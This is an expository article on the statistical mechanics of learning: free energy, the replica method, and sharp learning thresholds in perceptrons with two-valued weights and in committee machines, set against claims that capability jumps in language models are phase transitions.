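# Phase transitions in the statistical mechanics of learning as a model for capability jumps

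## What is a phase transition, and why is the term used of learning machines?

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system when an outside condition passes a definite value. At sea-level pressure, water turns to steam at 100 °C, and its density falls about 1,600-fold. Iron can stay magnetized without an external magnet up to about 770 °C, but not above that temperature. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the statistics of its particles, explains both changes. In the 1980s physicists began to apply the same methods to neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. From about 1990 they calculated that the error of some simple networks on new cases drops suddenly when the number of training examples per weight reaches a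 definite value.

The term has since spread to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. On some tasks small models score no better than chance and larger ones score well, with little in between. A capability jump is a steep rise in a model's score on a task over a small range of model size, data or training time. On a graph it looks much like a phase transition, but whether it is one depends on the physicists' definition, which is fairly exact.

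### Magnets, boiling water and free energy

The control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies, such as the temperature of a kettle. The order parameter is a measured quantity that is zero or small in one phase and large in the other. For water and steam, it is the density. For a magnet, it is the magnetization, which measures how far the atomic magnets (the "spins") line up with one another.

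Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, sorts transitions into two kinds by how the order parameter behaves. At a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as density does at the boiling point. At a continuous transition it grows from zero without a jump, but with a kink or some other mathematical singularity where the growth begins. A magnet whose spins can point only up or down shows both. As it cools with no external field, its magnetization grows continuously from zero below a critical temperature. If it stays below that temperature while an external field changes from slightly downward to slightly upward, the magnetization jumps from down to up.

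The suddenness comes from a contest between energy and entropy. The standard toy version of a magnet is the Ising model, a lattice of spins with values +1 or −1, in which neighbours have lower energy when they agree. At temperature $T$ the system wanders among its configurations, and it visits a configuration of energy $E$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Any one orderly configuration is therefore more probable than any one disorderly configuration, but the disorderly ones are far more numerous. Let the entropy $S$ be the logarithm of the number of configurations of a given kind. The total probability of that kind is then proportional to

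$$e^{S}\times e^{-E/T}=e^{-(E-TS)/T}.$$

A system in equilibrium minimizes its free energy, $F=E-TS$. At low temperature the energy term dominates and the spins align, while at high temperature the entropy term dominates and they point in random directions.

At a first-order transition, the curve of free energy against the order parameter has two valleys. Changing the control parameter raises one valley and lowers the other, and the transition lies where they are equally deep. A real system may stay in its original valley past that point. Clean water, for example, often stays liquid several degrees below freezing because a small seed of ice has to form first, and forming it raises the free energy. A state is called metastable if it does not have the lowest free energy but a barrier keeps the system in it for a long time. One sign of metastability is hysteresis, in which the change happens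 at one temperature during cooling and at another during heating.

### Why a true transition needs an infinite system

Strictly speaking, a finite system, such as the water in a kettle, cannot undergo a phase transition. Kadanoff gives a short argument for this. The free energy is $F=-T\ln Z$, where the partition function $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E/T}$ over all configurations. In a finite system, $Z$ is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so $Z$ and its logarithm are both smooth, and the free energy has no kink or jump. Only an infinite sum can produce one. This was not obvious to the people who developed the subject. Kadanoff repeats a story about a 1937 meeting in memory of the physicist Johannes van der Waals, where the audience could not agree whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

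Physicists therefore work in the thermodynamic limit, in which the system grows without bound while the control parameter stays fixed. As a finite system grows towards this limit, its response steepens. For example, if $N$ spins are coupled so strongly that they always point the same way, the only configurations are all up and all down, and in a field of strength $h$ (in units of temperature) the average magnetization is $\tanh(Nh)$. At $h=0.01$ a single spin has a magnetization of 0.01, a block of a hundred has 0.76, and a block of ten thousand has 1 to within any measurable error. Each of these curves is smooth, but the flip takes place over a narrower range of field as the block grows, always centred on $h=0$. Kadanoff's later *Theories of Matter* (2010) accordingly describes natural transitions as ones that look very sharp but are slightly rounded. The rounding is too small to notice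 in a litre of water, which has some $10^{25}$ molecules, but it is noticeable in a network of a few hundred weights. Finite-size scaling uses this rounding as evidence, inferring the behaviour of an infinite system from how the curves change as a finite one is enlarged.

Some steep changes never become transitions. Ising solved his model for spins in a single line and found no transition, even for an infinitely long line. A break in the alignment adds a fixed amount of energy but can occur at any of $N$ places, so in a long enough chain heat always produces breaks. The response to a field can still be very steep. When the coupling energy is twice the temperature, the slope of magnetization against field at $h=0$ is about 55 times that of a lone spin. But the slope is the same for a chain of a million spins as for a chain of a thousand. A change that stays smooth however large the system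 becomes, even if it is steep, is called a crossover. Distinguishing a crossover from a rounded transition requires curves from systems of several sizes.

### A student, a teacher and a temperature

To carry this over to learning, physicists needed a learning problem simple enough to solve exactly. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes the usual choice, a teacher-student model built from perceptrons. A perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced around 1960, is a network that takes $N$ inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs the sign of the sum. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs. Another, the student, is given only the inputs and labels and adjusts its weights to reproduce the labels.

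Two quantities describe how well the student does. The overlap $R$ is the normalized similarity between the student's and the teacher's weights, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The generalization error $\varepsilon_g$ is the probability of a wrong answer on a new case from the same source. For perceptrons one follows from the other by geometry. Each set of weights is a direction in $N$-dimensional space, and the plane at right angles to it divides the inputs that get +1 from those that get −1. Teacher and student disagree only on inputs that fall in the wedges between their two planes, so the error is the angle between the two directions as a share of a half turn:

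$$\varepsilon_g=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R.$$

An overlap of 0 gives an error of 50 per cent, the same as guessing. An overlap of 0.5 gives 33 per cent, and an overlap of 0.9 still gives 14 per cent.

A learning curve plots the expected error on new cases against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn that many people also use the term for a plot of performance against training steps, and prefer to call that a training curve. The distinction matters here because the classical physics results concern learning curves, while many reported jumps in modern networks appear on training curves. Viering and Loog also note that several theoretical works treat the ratio of input dimensions to examples as the essential variable. Neither number means much alone, because a thousand examples are plenty for ten weights but very few for a million. Physicists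 use the inverse ratio, the data ratio $\alpha$, which is the number of training examples divided by the number of weights, or by a quantity proportional to it. In the thermodynamic limit, both numbers go to infinity while $\alpha$ stays fixed.

So far this is geometry. Statistical mechanics enters with the training procedure. Suppose that training proposes small random changes to the weights, accepts every change that lowers the number of wrong answers on the training examples, and sometimes accepts a change that raises it. How often it accepts the bad ones depends on a noise level $T$. After a long run the chance of finding the network at a particular setting of the weights $\mathbf{W}$ is

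$$P(\mathbf{W})=\frac{e^{-E(\mathbf{W})/T}}{Z},$$

where $E(\mathbf{W})$ is the training error. This is the formula for the magnet, with new names for the symbols. In a piece of iron the couplings between atoms stay fixed and the spins fluctuate. In a network under training the examples stay fixed and the weights fluctuate, so the weights take the place of the particles, the training error that of the energy and the training noise that of the temperature. Nothing is hot. The gain, as Kinzel stresses, is that nobody has to follow the tangled path of the weights through training, because a sum over all possible weight settings gives the end state. The price is that the result holds only for training that runs long enough to reach equilibrium, and an ordinary training run may not.

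Entropy has a plain meaning here too: it measures how many students there are at a given overlap with the teacher. For a network with 100 weights that can each be only +1 or −1, about $10^{29}$ students agree with the teacher on exactly half the weights, which is an overlap of zero. One student agrees on all of them. Without data, a random student is almost surely useless for no deeper reason than that. Each example adds to the energy of the students that get it wrong. When the noise is strong the training error per weight is simply $\alpha\varepsilon_g$, and Kinzel writes the free energy per weight as

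$$f(R)=\alpha\,\varepsilon_g(R)-T\,S(R),$$

with $S(R)$ now the entropy per weight. More data make the first term larger, and the lowest point of $f$ moves toward better students. It may slide there smoothly, or a second valley may form near $R=1$ and overtake the first, in which case the student's overlap jumps. In the case that made the field's name, a perceptron with two-valued weights, it jumps all the way to perfect generalization.

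The jump is sharper in larger networks because the probability of an overlap $R$ is proportional to $e^{-Nf(R)/T}$. If one valley is deeper than another by $0.01T$ per weight, a network of 100 weights is about 2.7 times as likely to be at the bottom of the deeper valley as at the bottom of the other. For 10,000 weights, the factor is about $10^{43}$.

In a learning machine, unlike a pure magnet, the energy of each $\mathbf{W}$ depends on a randomly drawn set of examples. Theorists average the free energy over all possible sets using the replica method, a technique from the study of disordered magnets. Kinzel reports that in a large system this average agrees with the value for a single randomly chosen set. The results therefore describe the typical case, not the worst case that much of computer science theory studies.

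### How the term reached artificial intelligence

Physicists first used these tools to study memory. In 1982 John Hopfield proposed a network in which every neuron connects to every other and the connections store a set of patterns. The neurons fluctuate while the weights stay fixed. Daniel Amit and colleagues solved the model in the thermodynamic limit in 1985. With up to about 0.14 stored patterns per neuron, a network started from a damaged pattern recovers the original almost perfectly. Above that load, its final state has nothing in common with any stored pattern. The load is the control parameter, and the overlap with the stored pattern is the order parameter, which drops discontinuously. Elizabeth Gardner's work in 1988 then opened the way to applying these tools to learning from examples. Theorists of the time knew that results for infinite networks might not hold for finite ones.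 In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Chover (1987) proved that transitions exist in infinite arrays of model neurons and added that the corresponding finite arrays might have none, although their transient behaviour could still change qualitatively at critical settings.

A separate line of research began within artificial intelligence in 1987, when Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg published *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a theory of large computations in which one process triggers others. *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) explains the core of the theory. If each process triggers $z$ others on average, the expected number of processes that result from one, including itself, is $1+z+z^2+\dots=1/(1-z)$. This number is 10 at $z=0.9$ and 100 at $z=0.99$, and it diverges at $z=1$. If the chain of triggers has a maximum length, the number rises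 smoothly instead of diverging.

Huberman and Hogg tested the theory the same year with Jeff Shrager. *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (Shrager, Hogg and Huberman, 1987) simulated a model of memory in which activity spreads along links between related concepts and fades with time. They placed between 20 and 100 random links among 100 nodes, kept one node active and counted how many others became active, running 25 trials per setting. The theory for an infinite network puts the threshold at an average of one link per node, which for 100 nodes means 50 links, since each link touches two nodes. The share of active nodes rose smoothly, as expected for such a small network, but its relative fluctuations across trials peaked near the predicted 50 links. They also raised the inflow of activity relative to the rate of fading, and total activity surged when the two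 were equal. The networks were not trained. The control parameters were links per node and the ratio of inflow to fading, and the theory's infinite limit was in the number of nodes.

During the 1990s the idea became established in the study of hard search problems, where a program looks for values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of constraints. Selman (1995), in *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions*, placed the hard cases at a critical ratio of constraints to variables.

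Wei, Tay and colleagues later applied the term to language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", measuring scale by training compute or the number of parameters (the modern word for weights). They write that when score is plotted against scale, performance on such an ability stays near chance up to a critical threshold and then rises well above chance, a qualitative change that "is also known as a *phase transition*". They cite Huberman and Hogg for the phrase and explain it as a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems.

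The borrowing is partly right, since Shrager and colleagues do say that features which are hard to notice in small systems can play a large role in bigger ones. But in their theory the threshold is one link per node, whatever the network's size. Making the network larger sharpens the transition but does not push the network past the threshold. In the 2022 definition, increasing size does trigger the transition, so the quantity on the horizontal axis is the one that physicists would take to infinity. Wei and colleagues and Kadanoff both draw on Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Wei and colleagues take from it that quantitative changes can bring qualitative ones. Kadanoff, whose title is a homage to the essay, draws the narrower lesson that infinitely many particles behave differently from any finite number.

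Researchers disagree about whether the term fits language models. The review *Emergence* (2025) holds that "phase transition" is more than a physics metaphor for these models and that the work of Wei and colleagues made it concrete and rigorous. This claim is hard to reconcile with their 2022 definition, which includes no limit of infinite size and no order parameter apart from the benchmark score. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue nearly the opposite, that very few features of language models, including abrupt benchmark gains, have much to do with any technical sense of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the 2022 definition, but adds that other researchers dispute whether the gains are sudden.

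### Four criteria

A capability jump is a phase transition in the physicists' sense if it meets four conditions. Testing for these conditions should settle such a dispute.

1. **There is a size that can grow while the kind of problem stays the same.** A larger magnet is more of the same iron, and a larger perceptron can face a larger teacher of the same type. For a trained language model this is less clear. Krakauer and colleagues point out that physics deals with great numbers of identical or nearly identical parts, whereas training alters every part of a network individually, in response to a complicated environment.

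2. **The control parameter does not itself depend on size.** Temperature qualifies, and so do the data ratio and Selman's constraints per variable. The choice can be delicate. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor observe that a random graph becomes connected at a sharp value of the average number of links per node, but that this value depends on the size of the graph. It grows as the logarithm of the number of nodes, from about 7 for a thousand nodes to about 14 for a million. Divide by the logarithm, and the threshold stays in one place.

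3. **There is an order parameter other than the score to be explained.** For the perceptron it is the overlap with the teacher, which accounts for the error rate. Textbook definitions do not insist on this, since a singular free energy is enough for them. But nobody can write down the free energy of a large language model, and if the only sign of the transition is the jump in the score, then to call the jump a transition explains nothing.

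4. **The change steepens with size around a fixed point.** The essay *Phase Transitions* reports this of search problems, whose transitions become more abrupt as the problems grow. Ising's chain fails here, however steep its response. "Fixed" means fixed as the size grows. The boiling point of water shifts with air pressure and boiling is a transition all the same, so it is no objection that, as Wei and colleagues remark, better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears.

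## Why does a network with two-valued weights suddenly learn a rule perfectly?

Physicists often call a perceptron with weights of +1 and −1 the Ising perceptron, because the spins in Ising's model of a magnet take the same two values. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) calculated that the generalization error can drop discontinuously to zero when the weights are discrete. Györgyi found the same jump that year. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) then set out the theory at length in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*. They used two simple approximations. One assumes very noisy training, and the other replaces a difficult average with an easy one. When the student can represent the teacher's rule exactly, both approximations come close to the exact answer and show where the jump comes from.

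### Training with strong noise

Teacher and student each have $N$ weights of +1 or −1. The free energy per weight given earlier, $f(R)=\alpha\,\varepsilon_g(R)-T\,S(R)$, uses the student's error on new cases in place of its error on the training examples. The two errors generally differ, because training fits the weights to the particular examples drawn. They agree when the noise $T$ is very strong and the number of examples grows in proportion to it. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, describes this limit in layman's terms: "Almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples". Each example has hardly any influence on the weights, but there are so many that they cover the possible inputs evenly.

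In this limit the data ratio and the noise matter only through their quotient $\alpha/T$, which most papers write as $\beta\alpha$ with $\beta=1/T$. A student with 17 examples per weight at $T=10$ is in roughly the same position as one with 170 at $T=100$. Dividing the free energy by $T$ gives

$$\frac{f(R)}{T}=\frac{\alpha}{T}\,\varepsilon(R)-S(R),\qquad \varepsilon(R)=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R .$$

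The entropy $S(R)$ follows from counting. A student with overlap $R$ agrees with the teacher on a fraction $(1+R)/2$ of the weights and disagrees on the remaining $(1-R)/2$. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose which weights disagree, divided by $N$, is

$$S(R)=-\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2}-\frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

This is $\ln 2\approx0.693$ at $R=0$ and zero at $R=1$. (The 1997 text by Kinzel prints the part that depends on $R$ without its minus sign, which would make the entropy largest at the teacher.)

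At $\alpha/T=1.5$ the free energy is lowest at an overlap of 0.50, which means an error of 33 per cent. The error term there is 0.499 and the entropy is 0.561, so the free energy is −0.062. A perfect student has no error and no entropy, so its free energy is zero whatever the amount of data. The imperfect state has the lower free energy, and the network stays in it. At $\alpha/T=1.8$ the imperfect state has moved to an overlap of 0.63, an error of 28 per cent, and its free energy has risen to +0.031, so the perfect state now has the lower free energy.

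The valleys are equally deep at $\alpha/T\approx1.69$, the value that both Kinzel and Biehl give. (A closer calculation gives 1.696.) There, the imperfect student has an overlap $R$ of about 0.58 and an error of about 0.30. Slightly more data makes the equilibrium error jump from about 0.30 to 0. This is a first-order transition, with $\alpha/T$ as the control parameter and $R$ as the order parameter.

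The perfect state is a local minimum of the free energy even when data are scarce. If a student has a small fraction $\delta$ of its weights wrong, its error is about $(2/\pi)\sqrt{\delta}$ and its entropy is about $\delta\,(1+\ln(1/\delta))$. Reducing $\delta$ from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent cuts the error tenfold, from 0.064 to 0.0064, but cuts the entropy about 55-fold, from 0.056 to 0.0010. For any positive $\alpha/T$, the error term therefore exceeds the entropy term close enough to the teacher, so a small move away from the teacher raises the free energy.

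A hill in the free energy separates the two valleys and makes the transition hard in practice. At $\alpha/T=1.8$, the top of the hill is at an overlap of 0.95 and a free energy of 0.065, which is 0.034 above the floor of the imperfect valley. This difference is per weight, so a network of 1,000 weights is about $10^{15}$ times less likely to be at the top of the hill than at the bottom of the imperfect valley. The network may therefore stay at a 28 per cent error for a very long time, even though a perfect state has lower free energy.

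This metastable state survives until $\alpha/T\approx2.08$. There the local minimum and maximum of the free energy merge, at an overlap of 0.83 and an error of about 0.19, and beyond that value the free energy falls all the way to the teacher. An untrained network that receives more and more data may therefore jump to perfect learning at 2.08 instead of 1.69. If data are then removed, it can remain perfect at values of $\alpha/T$ well below 1.69. Biehl reports that simulations of training have shown this kind of hysteresis.

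### Learning without noise

Strong noise is an odd way to train a network. It is more natural to ask how many examples determine the teacher if the student must agree with all of them. In this noise-free limit, training error is penalized so heavily that the free energy depends only on the number of students that fit all the examples.

With 100 weights, about $2.5\times10^{17}$ students match the teacher on exactly 85 of them. These students have an overlap of 0.70 with the teacher and an error of 25 per cent, so each random example eliminates on average a quarter of those that remain. The expected number of survivors is about 53,000 after 100 examples and 0.02 after 150. Students with a single wrong weight have an error of only 6.4 per cent and are much harder to eliminate, but there are just 100 of them to begin with, and the expected number left after 100 examples is 0.14. At that point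 the students with one wrong weight are probably all gone, while many less accurate students remain.

In general a student with error $\varepsilon$ agrees with all $\alpha N$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha N}$, so the expected number of survivors at overlap $R$ is

$$e^{N\,[\,S(R)+\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon(R))\,]}.$$

At any overlap where the bracket is positive, the expected number of students grows exponentially with the size of the network. Once the bracket is negative at every overlap below 1, the expected number of wrong students goes to zero. This happens at $\alpha\approx1.45$, and the last overlap at which the bracket reaches zero is about 0.70. By this count, the last wrong students to be ruled out still get a quarter of new cases wrong, and no wrong students with a lower error rate remain after them.

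*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, turns this count into a bound that holds for any training method that fits all the examples. It also shows that for $\alpha$ between 1 and 1.45, the students that fit all the examples form a ring around the teacher, which narrows as data arrive. At 1.2 examples per weight, the formula puts the ring's inner edge at an error of 12 per cent and its outer edge at 43 per cent, with only the teacher itself inside the ring.

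Proofs soon followed the physicists' calculations. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that with 2.0821 examples per weight, almost surely no wrong student fits the data. To the digits given, the metastable state disappears under strong noise at the same value. In 1992 Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered the figure to 1.44797. The expected number of wrong students that fit the examples grows exponentially with $N$ up to that value and shrinks above it, but only exponentially in $\sqrt{N}$. The decline is slower because some wrong students are nearly right. A student with one wrong weight has an error of about $0.64/\sqrt{N}$, so over $\alpha N$ examples it makes a number of mistakes proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ on average.

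Textbook learning theory would not have predicted this. Its simplest bound takes the total number of students, $2^N$, and treats every student above a given error as though it were exactly at that error. The bound is valid, but it overstates the chance that the students with higher error fit all the examples. To guarantee perfect learning, the bound must fall below the smallest error that a wrong student can have. Haussler and colleagues point out that this takes a number of examples proportional to $N^{3/2}$, or about 1.1 million for 10,000 weights. Counting the students separately at each level of error reduces the figure to about 14,500.

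### From the average to the typical case: the replica method

The figure of 1.45 is an upper bound, and the true threshold is lower. If the expected number of wrong survivors is close to zero, there are almost surely none, but the expected number can be large even when there are usually none. Suppose that one training set in a thousand leaves a million wrong students and the other 999 leave none. The average is then a thousand, even though almost every training set leaves only the teacher. Something like this happens because similar students tend to survive or fail together, as Haussler and colleagues note.

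The remedy is to average the logarithm of the number of survivors instead of the number itself. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain the reason using products of random numbers. The number of survivors behaves like a product of many random factors, one for each example, and a few unusually large values dominate the mean of such a product. If a thousand factors each lie anywhere between 1 and 2 with equal chance, the mean of the product is about 200 million times its typical value. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, whose average is close to its typical value. The average of the logarithm can never exceed the logarithm of the plain average, which is why the simple count errs on the high side.

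Averaging a logarithm over all possible training sets is hard, however, and this is what the replica method is for. Call the number of consistent students $Z$. The method starts from the identity

$$\langle\ln Z\rangle=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\langle Z^{n}\rangle-1}{n},$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over training sets. The identity itself is elementary. If $Z=1000$, then $Z^{0.001}$ is 1.00693, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.001 gives 6.93, close to the true logarithm of 6.91.

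The calculation then proceeds in four steps.

1. Let $n$ be a whole number. $Z^n$ is then the number of ways to pick $n$ students, the "replicas", that all agree with the same examples. Its average is manageable because the examples are independent. One needs only the probability that all $n$ students answer a single random example correctly, raised to the power $\alpha N$.

2. That probability depends on the angles between the students and the teacher, and on the angles among the students themselves. The replicas did not influence one another at the start. After the averaging they are linked, because they all had to satisfy the same data. The overlaps that describe these links become the order parameters.

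3. For large $N$, one set of overlaps contributes overwhelmingly more than all the others, for the same reason that one valley of the free energy wins. It is enough to find that set.

4. Assume a pattern for the overlaps, in the simplest case that all pairs of replicas are equally similar. The result is a formula in which $n$ appears as an ordinary number, and one lets it go to zero.

The last step is notorious because it applies a formula derived for 1, 2 or 3 students to a number of students between 0 and 1. The method also exchanges the order of two limits. Haussler and colleagues wanted rigour, so they avoided it, though they granted that it gives exact results when used correctly.

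In the teacher-student case, if the teacher's weights were chosen at random, the examples don't distinguish the teacher from the students that fit them. Two random consistent students are therefore as similar to each other, on average, as either is to the teacher, so a single overlap describes both similarities. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) adds that typical solutions are isolated from one another at every data ratio, and that the teacher is also isolated and differs from them only in its generalization error.

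As under strong noise, two states compete, but here the comparison is between their entropies. The perfect state consists of one student, so its entropy is $\ln 1=0$. The imperfect state has positive entropy as long as exponentially many wrong students fit a typical training set. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) describes the same structure for a perceptron whose output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. The teacher is a local maximum of the entropy function at every data ratio and becomes the global maximum once the data ratio passes the threshold. For the ordinary perceptron with two-valued weights, the threshold is $\alpha\approx1.249$. Older papers and some recent ones, including *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, give 1.245 for the same transition.

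A threshold of $\alpha = 1.249$ is plausible given how much information the labels can carry. Picking one teacher out of $2^N$ takes $N$ bits, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so any method needs at least $N$ examples, which means $\alpha$ must be at least 1. A label carries a full bit only if the student cannot predict it at all, so labels carry less information as the student improves. By the threshold, they have supplied 0.80 bits each on average.

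### From prediction to theorem

For almost three decades, the value 1.249 rested on the replica method, which nobody had justified for this problem. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved that the replica formula for the free energy is exact in the limit of infinite size. Their proof covers a large family of problems, including the perceptron, in which each output depends on a weighted sum of random inputs, possibly with noise. From the formula they derived the lowest error that any method can reach on new cases.

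The proof by Barbier and colleagues uses a technique called adaptive interpolation instead of the replica trick, so it does not have to make sense of "zero students". A continuous path connects the difficult problem, in which every label depends on all the weights, to a much easier one, in which the student receives a separate noisy observation of each weight. The easier problem has an explicit solution. Barbier and colleagues follow the free energy along the path, which they choose so that the terms they cannot compute either vanish or have a known sign. This gives an upper and a lower bound on the free energy, and the two meet at the value that the replica method had predicted.

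For the perceptron with two-valued weights, the formula gives a sudden drop in generalization error to zero at 1.249 examples per weight. The formula is proved, but the number comes from a computer evaluation that Barbier and colleagues did carefully, without formal bounds on the rounding error. Two assumptions matter more: the inputs are independent random numbers with no structure, and the student is given the form of the teacher's rule, including that the weights are +1 or −1. The threshold also marks only the point at which the examples are enough to identify the teacher, and the efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analyse needs about 1.493 examples per weight to find it.

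### Why continuous weights improve gradually

The jump disappears if the weights can take any real value, with only the length of the weight vector fixed. The error is still $\arccos(R)/\pi$ and the examples are the same, so the difference in behavior comes entirely from the entropy.

With continuous weights there are infinitely many students at each overlap, so one measures their volume. The students at overlap $R$ lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ in a space of about $N$ dimensions, and the logarithm of its volume per weight is, up to a constant,

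$$S(R)=\tfrac12\ln(1-R^2)=\ln\sin(\pi\varepsilon).$$

At $R=1$ this entropy is minus infinity. Each time a small error is halved, the radius halves and the volume is divided by $2^N$, which reduces the entropy by 0.69 per weight. With two-valued weights the total entropy is only 0.69 per weight, and removing the last few per cent of the error reduces it very little.

The entropy lost per unit of error removed determines the learning curve. In equilibrium under strong noise, a network settles at the error where this ratio equals $\alpha/T$. If the ratio were lower, reducing the error further would lower the free energy.

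| Error on new cases | Price with weights of +1 or −1 | Price with continuous weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 30% | 1.71 | 2.28 |
| 19% | 2.08 | 4.62 |
| 10% | 1.79 | 9.67 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 19.8 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 100 |

With continuous weights, the entropy falls without limit as the error shrinks to zero, so each value of $\alpha/T$ gives exactly one error. The solution is Biehl's result, $R=\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+\pi^2}$, where his $\alpha$ is our $\alpha/T$. For large amounts of data, the error is close to $T/\alpha$, so ten times the data gives about a tenth of the error. The error falls smoothly throughout, with no sudden drop.

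With two-valued weights, the entropy lost per unit reduction in error rises to a maximum of 2.08 at an error of 0.19, then falls. Once the student's error drops below 0.19, each further reduction requires a smaller loss of entropy than the last, so the error falls all the way to zero. The metastable state disappears at this maximum. The equilibrium jump comes earlier because it depends on the average entropy lost per unit of error when all the remaining error is removed at once. Going from an error of 0.303 to zero lowers the entropy by 0.514, and dividing 0.514 by 0.303 gives the threshold of 1.69.

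The same thing happens when training has no noise. With continuous weights, the expected volume of consistent students at error $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $e^{N[\ln\sin(\pi\varepsilon)+\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)]}$, which for large $\alpha$ is greatest near $\varepsilon=1/\alpha$. The constant in front of $1/\alpha$ is unreliable because this is again a plain average, not a typical value, but Biehl reports that the replica method confirms the $1/\alpha$ decline. Barbier and colleagues also find that error falls smoothly, with no transition, when some of the teacher's weights are zero and the rest follow a bell curve.

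Lucibello and Malatesta compare continuous and two-valued weights geometrically. Continuous weight vectors of fixed length form the surface of a sphere. Each example cuts the sphere in half and rules out the half that gives the wrong label. The remaining vectors form a single connected patch that contains the teacher and shrinks steadily as examples are added. The vectors with entries of +1 and −1 are the corners of a cube inscribed in the sphere. The patch is the same in both cases, but a student with two-valued weights can use only the corners inside it. By 1.249 examples per weight, a typical patch still contains continuous students that make many mistakes, but the only corner left in it is the teacher.

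Sompolinsky and colleagues had already made roughly this distinction. They showed that the error falls as the inverse of the number of examples whenever the training error is a smooth function of continuously varying weights, and they found the jump in perceptrons with discrete weights. Seung and colleagues said, a little more cautiously, that a discontinuous transition can occur in networks that are not smooth in this sense, depending on the form of the nonlinearity and on whether the student can represent the rule.

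## Which learning problems have sharp thresholds, and which improve smoothly?

With weights of +1 and −1, the jump to perfect learning originates close to the teacher, where removing the last errors reduces entropy very little. Continuous weights remove that cause, and the continuous perceptron improves smoothly. Some other networks with continuous weights still jump, but their jump originates where the student has no overlap with the teacher yet.

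For continuous weights the entropy per weight is $\tfrac12\ln(1-R^2)$, so a small overlap $R$ lowers the entropy by about $R^2/2$. A perceptron's error near $R=0$ is about $\tfrac12-R/\pi$, so its error falls in proportion to $R$. For small $R$ this outweighs the entropy loss, and even a little data produces some overlap. In problems where the error falls in proportion to $R^2$, the two effects grow at the same rate, and the data ratio decides which is larger. The overlap is then zero below a critical ratio and normally grows continuously above it. If the reduction in error starts at $R^3$ or a higher power, the entropy loss is always larger close to $R=0$. A large overlap may still have a lower free energy than no overlap, but the student can only reach it by a jump.

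The gain proportional to $R$ usually disappears because of a symmetry, a change to the student's weights that leaves all its outputs the same. The relevant symmetries are exchanging hidden units and reversing signs.

### Committees whose members can change places

A committee machine consists of several perceptrons, called hidden units, and outputs their majority vote on each input. Kinzel describes a 1992 calculation by Schwarze and colleagues for a committee of three, trained with strong noise on examples from a single perceptron, the teacher. All weights are +1 or −1. The order parameters are the three units' overlaps with the teacher, $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, and their overlaps with one another.

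With few examples, the three units have equal overlaps, and the error falls smoothly as examples are added. At a first threshold, one unit suddenly matches the teacher exactly ($R_1=1$), while the other two remain imperfect and equal to each other. The committee is then wrong only when both imperfect units are wrong. Two units guessing independently would both be wrong a quarter of the time, and in equilibrium these two do no worse, so the error after the first jump is at most 25 per cent. At a second threshold, another unit matches the teacher and the error drops to zero. The third unit's vote no longer matters, and its overlap falls to zero.

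Entropy explains why the three units do not all come to match the teacher at the same time. Only one setting of the weights makes all three units copies of the teacher. If two units copy the teacher and the third can take any weights, there are $2^N$ settings, all of which give perfect answers.

This example mixes two causes, because two-valued weights can produce a jump without any hidden units. Two calculations for committees with very many hidden units separate them. Schwarze and Hertz (1992), in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, gave each hidden unit its own share of the inputs. With continuous weights, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples per weight, but with two-valued weights, generalization jumps from poor to perfect, and a wide region of metastability follows. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization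 in Large Committee Machines*, connected every hidden unit to every input and found first-order transitions for both kinds of weight.

In the first design, each hidden unit has its own inputs, which determine which teacher unit it should copy. In the second, any two hidden units can be swapped without changing the output, so training must determine which student unit corresponds to which teacher unit before the student can copy them individually. Specialization is the point at which individual hidden units of the student align with those of the teacher.

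A student can reduce its error somewhat without specializing. In the fully connected machine, Schwarze and Hertz found that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, the error levels off above zero. That many examples can teach the student the average direction of the teacher's units, but not the individual units. For a large committee whose units are unrelated to one another, a perceptron pointing exactly in this average direction would still get about 21 per cent of new cases wrong. The discontinuous drop in error requires a number of examples proportional to the number of weights.

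### The parity machine: perfect recall with no generalization

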